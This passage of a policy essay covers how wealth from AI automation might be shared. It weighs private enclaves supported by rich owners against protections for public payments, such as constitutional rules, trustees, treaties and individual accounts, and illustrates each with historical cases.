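Enclaves suit concentrated wealth because a very rich owner could easily support a small population. Someone who spent 4 percent of a $100 billion fortune each year could pay 250,000 people $16,000 each. Those people would have whatever rights their contracts gave them and no claim on the rest of the fortune, while everyone outside the enclave would get nothing.

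The railroad car maker George Pullman ran a company town near Chicago. During the depression of 1893 and 1894, he cut wages but not the rents on company houses. His workers went on strike, and federal troops helped defeat them. Residents of an automated enclave would not be able to strike, because its owner would not need their labor.

Supporters of enclaves argue that owners will have to treat residents well because residents can leave. This argument is reasonable for engineers and investors, whom several enclaves might want. It is much weaker for people who have lost their work to machines, because an owner who supports them without needing their work saves money when they leave.

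### Making a promise hard to revoke

Each method of protecting a program from later governments has a weakness.

| Protection | What it does well | How a later government can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional rule | Stops ordinary laws from changing the promise | Use whatever the wording leaves open |
| Independent trustees | Keep politicians out of daily decisions | Replace the trustees or change their instructions |
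| Treaty | Makes other countries part of the promise | Withdraw after giving notice |
| Individual title | Puts assets in people's own names | Stop new deposits, or take over the accounts |

A constitutional rule protects only what it covers explicitly. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's fund but leaves the dividend to the legislature. To protect a payment as well, the rule would have to specify who receives it, how officials calculate it and how it grows. Amending the US Constitution takes the approval of 38 states, so a small minority could block the repeal of such a rule, but also its adoption.

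Trustees are safer from political control if they work outside the government. In 1819 the Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from rewriting Dartmouth College's charter to take control of it. If AI companies gave shares to a private trust for all citizens, those shares would probably be harder for Congress to take than shares in a federal fund. But voters couldn't easily remove trustees who served the companies or themselves, so the trust would need to publish its accounts and give citizens a way to sue.

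Treaties now often protect owners better than citizens, as Próspera's claim against Honduras suggests. Some still apply for years after a country leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing energy investments for another 20 years. Governments could put a similar clause in an agreement to share AI revenue, but they would struggle to enforce it against a country as powerful as the United States.

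Individually owned accounts have survived a change of government better than Sweden's collective funds did. From 2005 Britain gave children their own savings accounts, called Child Trust Funds, usually with £250 from the government. A new government ended the deposits within a year of taking office in 2010, but about six million children kept their accounts. Shares in citizens' own names would probably also survive a change of government, even if new contributions stopped.

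Governments sometimes take private accounts. Argentina took over its private pension system in 2008, with assets of nearly $30 billion, and Poland transferred about half of its private pension funds' assets to the state in 2014. Both governments replaced what they took with promises of state pensions, which made the loss harder to see, and people could not draw on those savings until they retired. A government would find it harder to quietly take an account that paid a monthly income.
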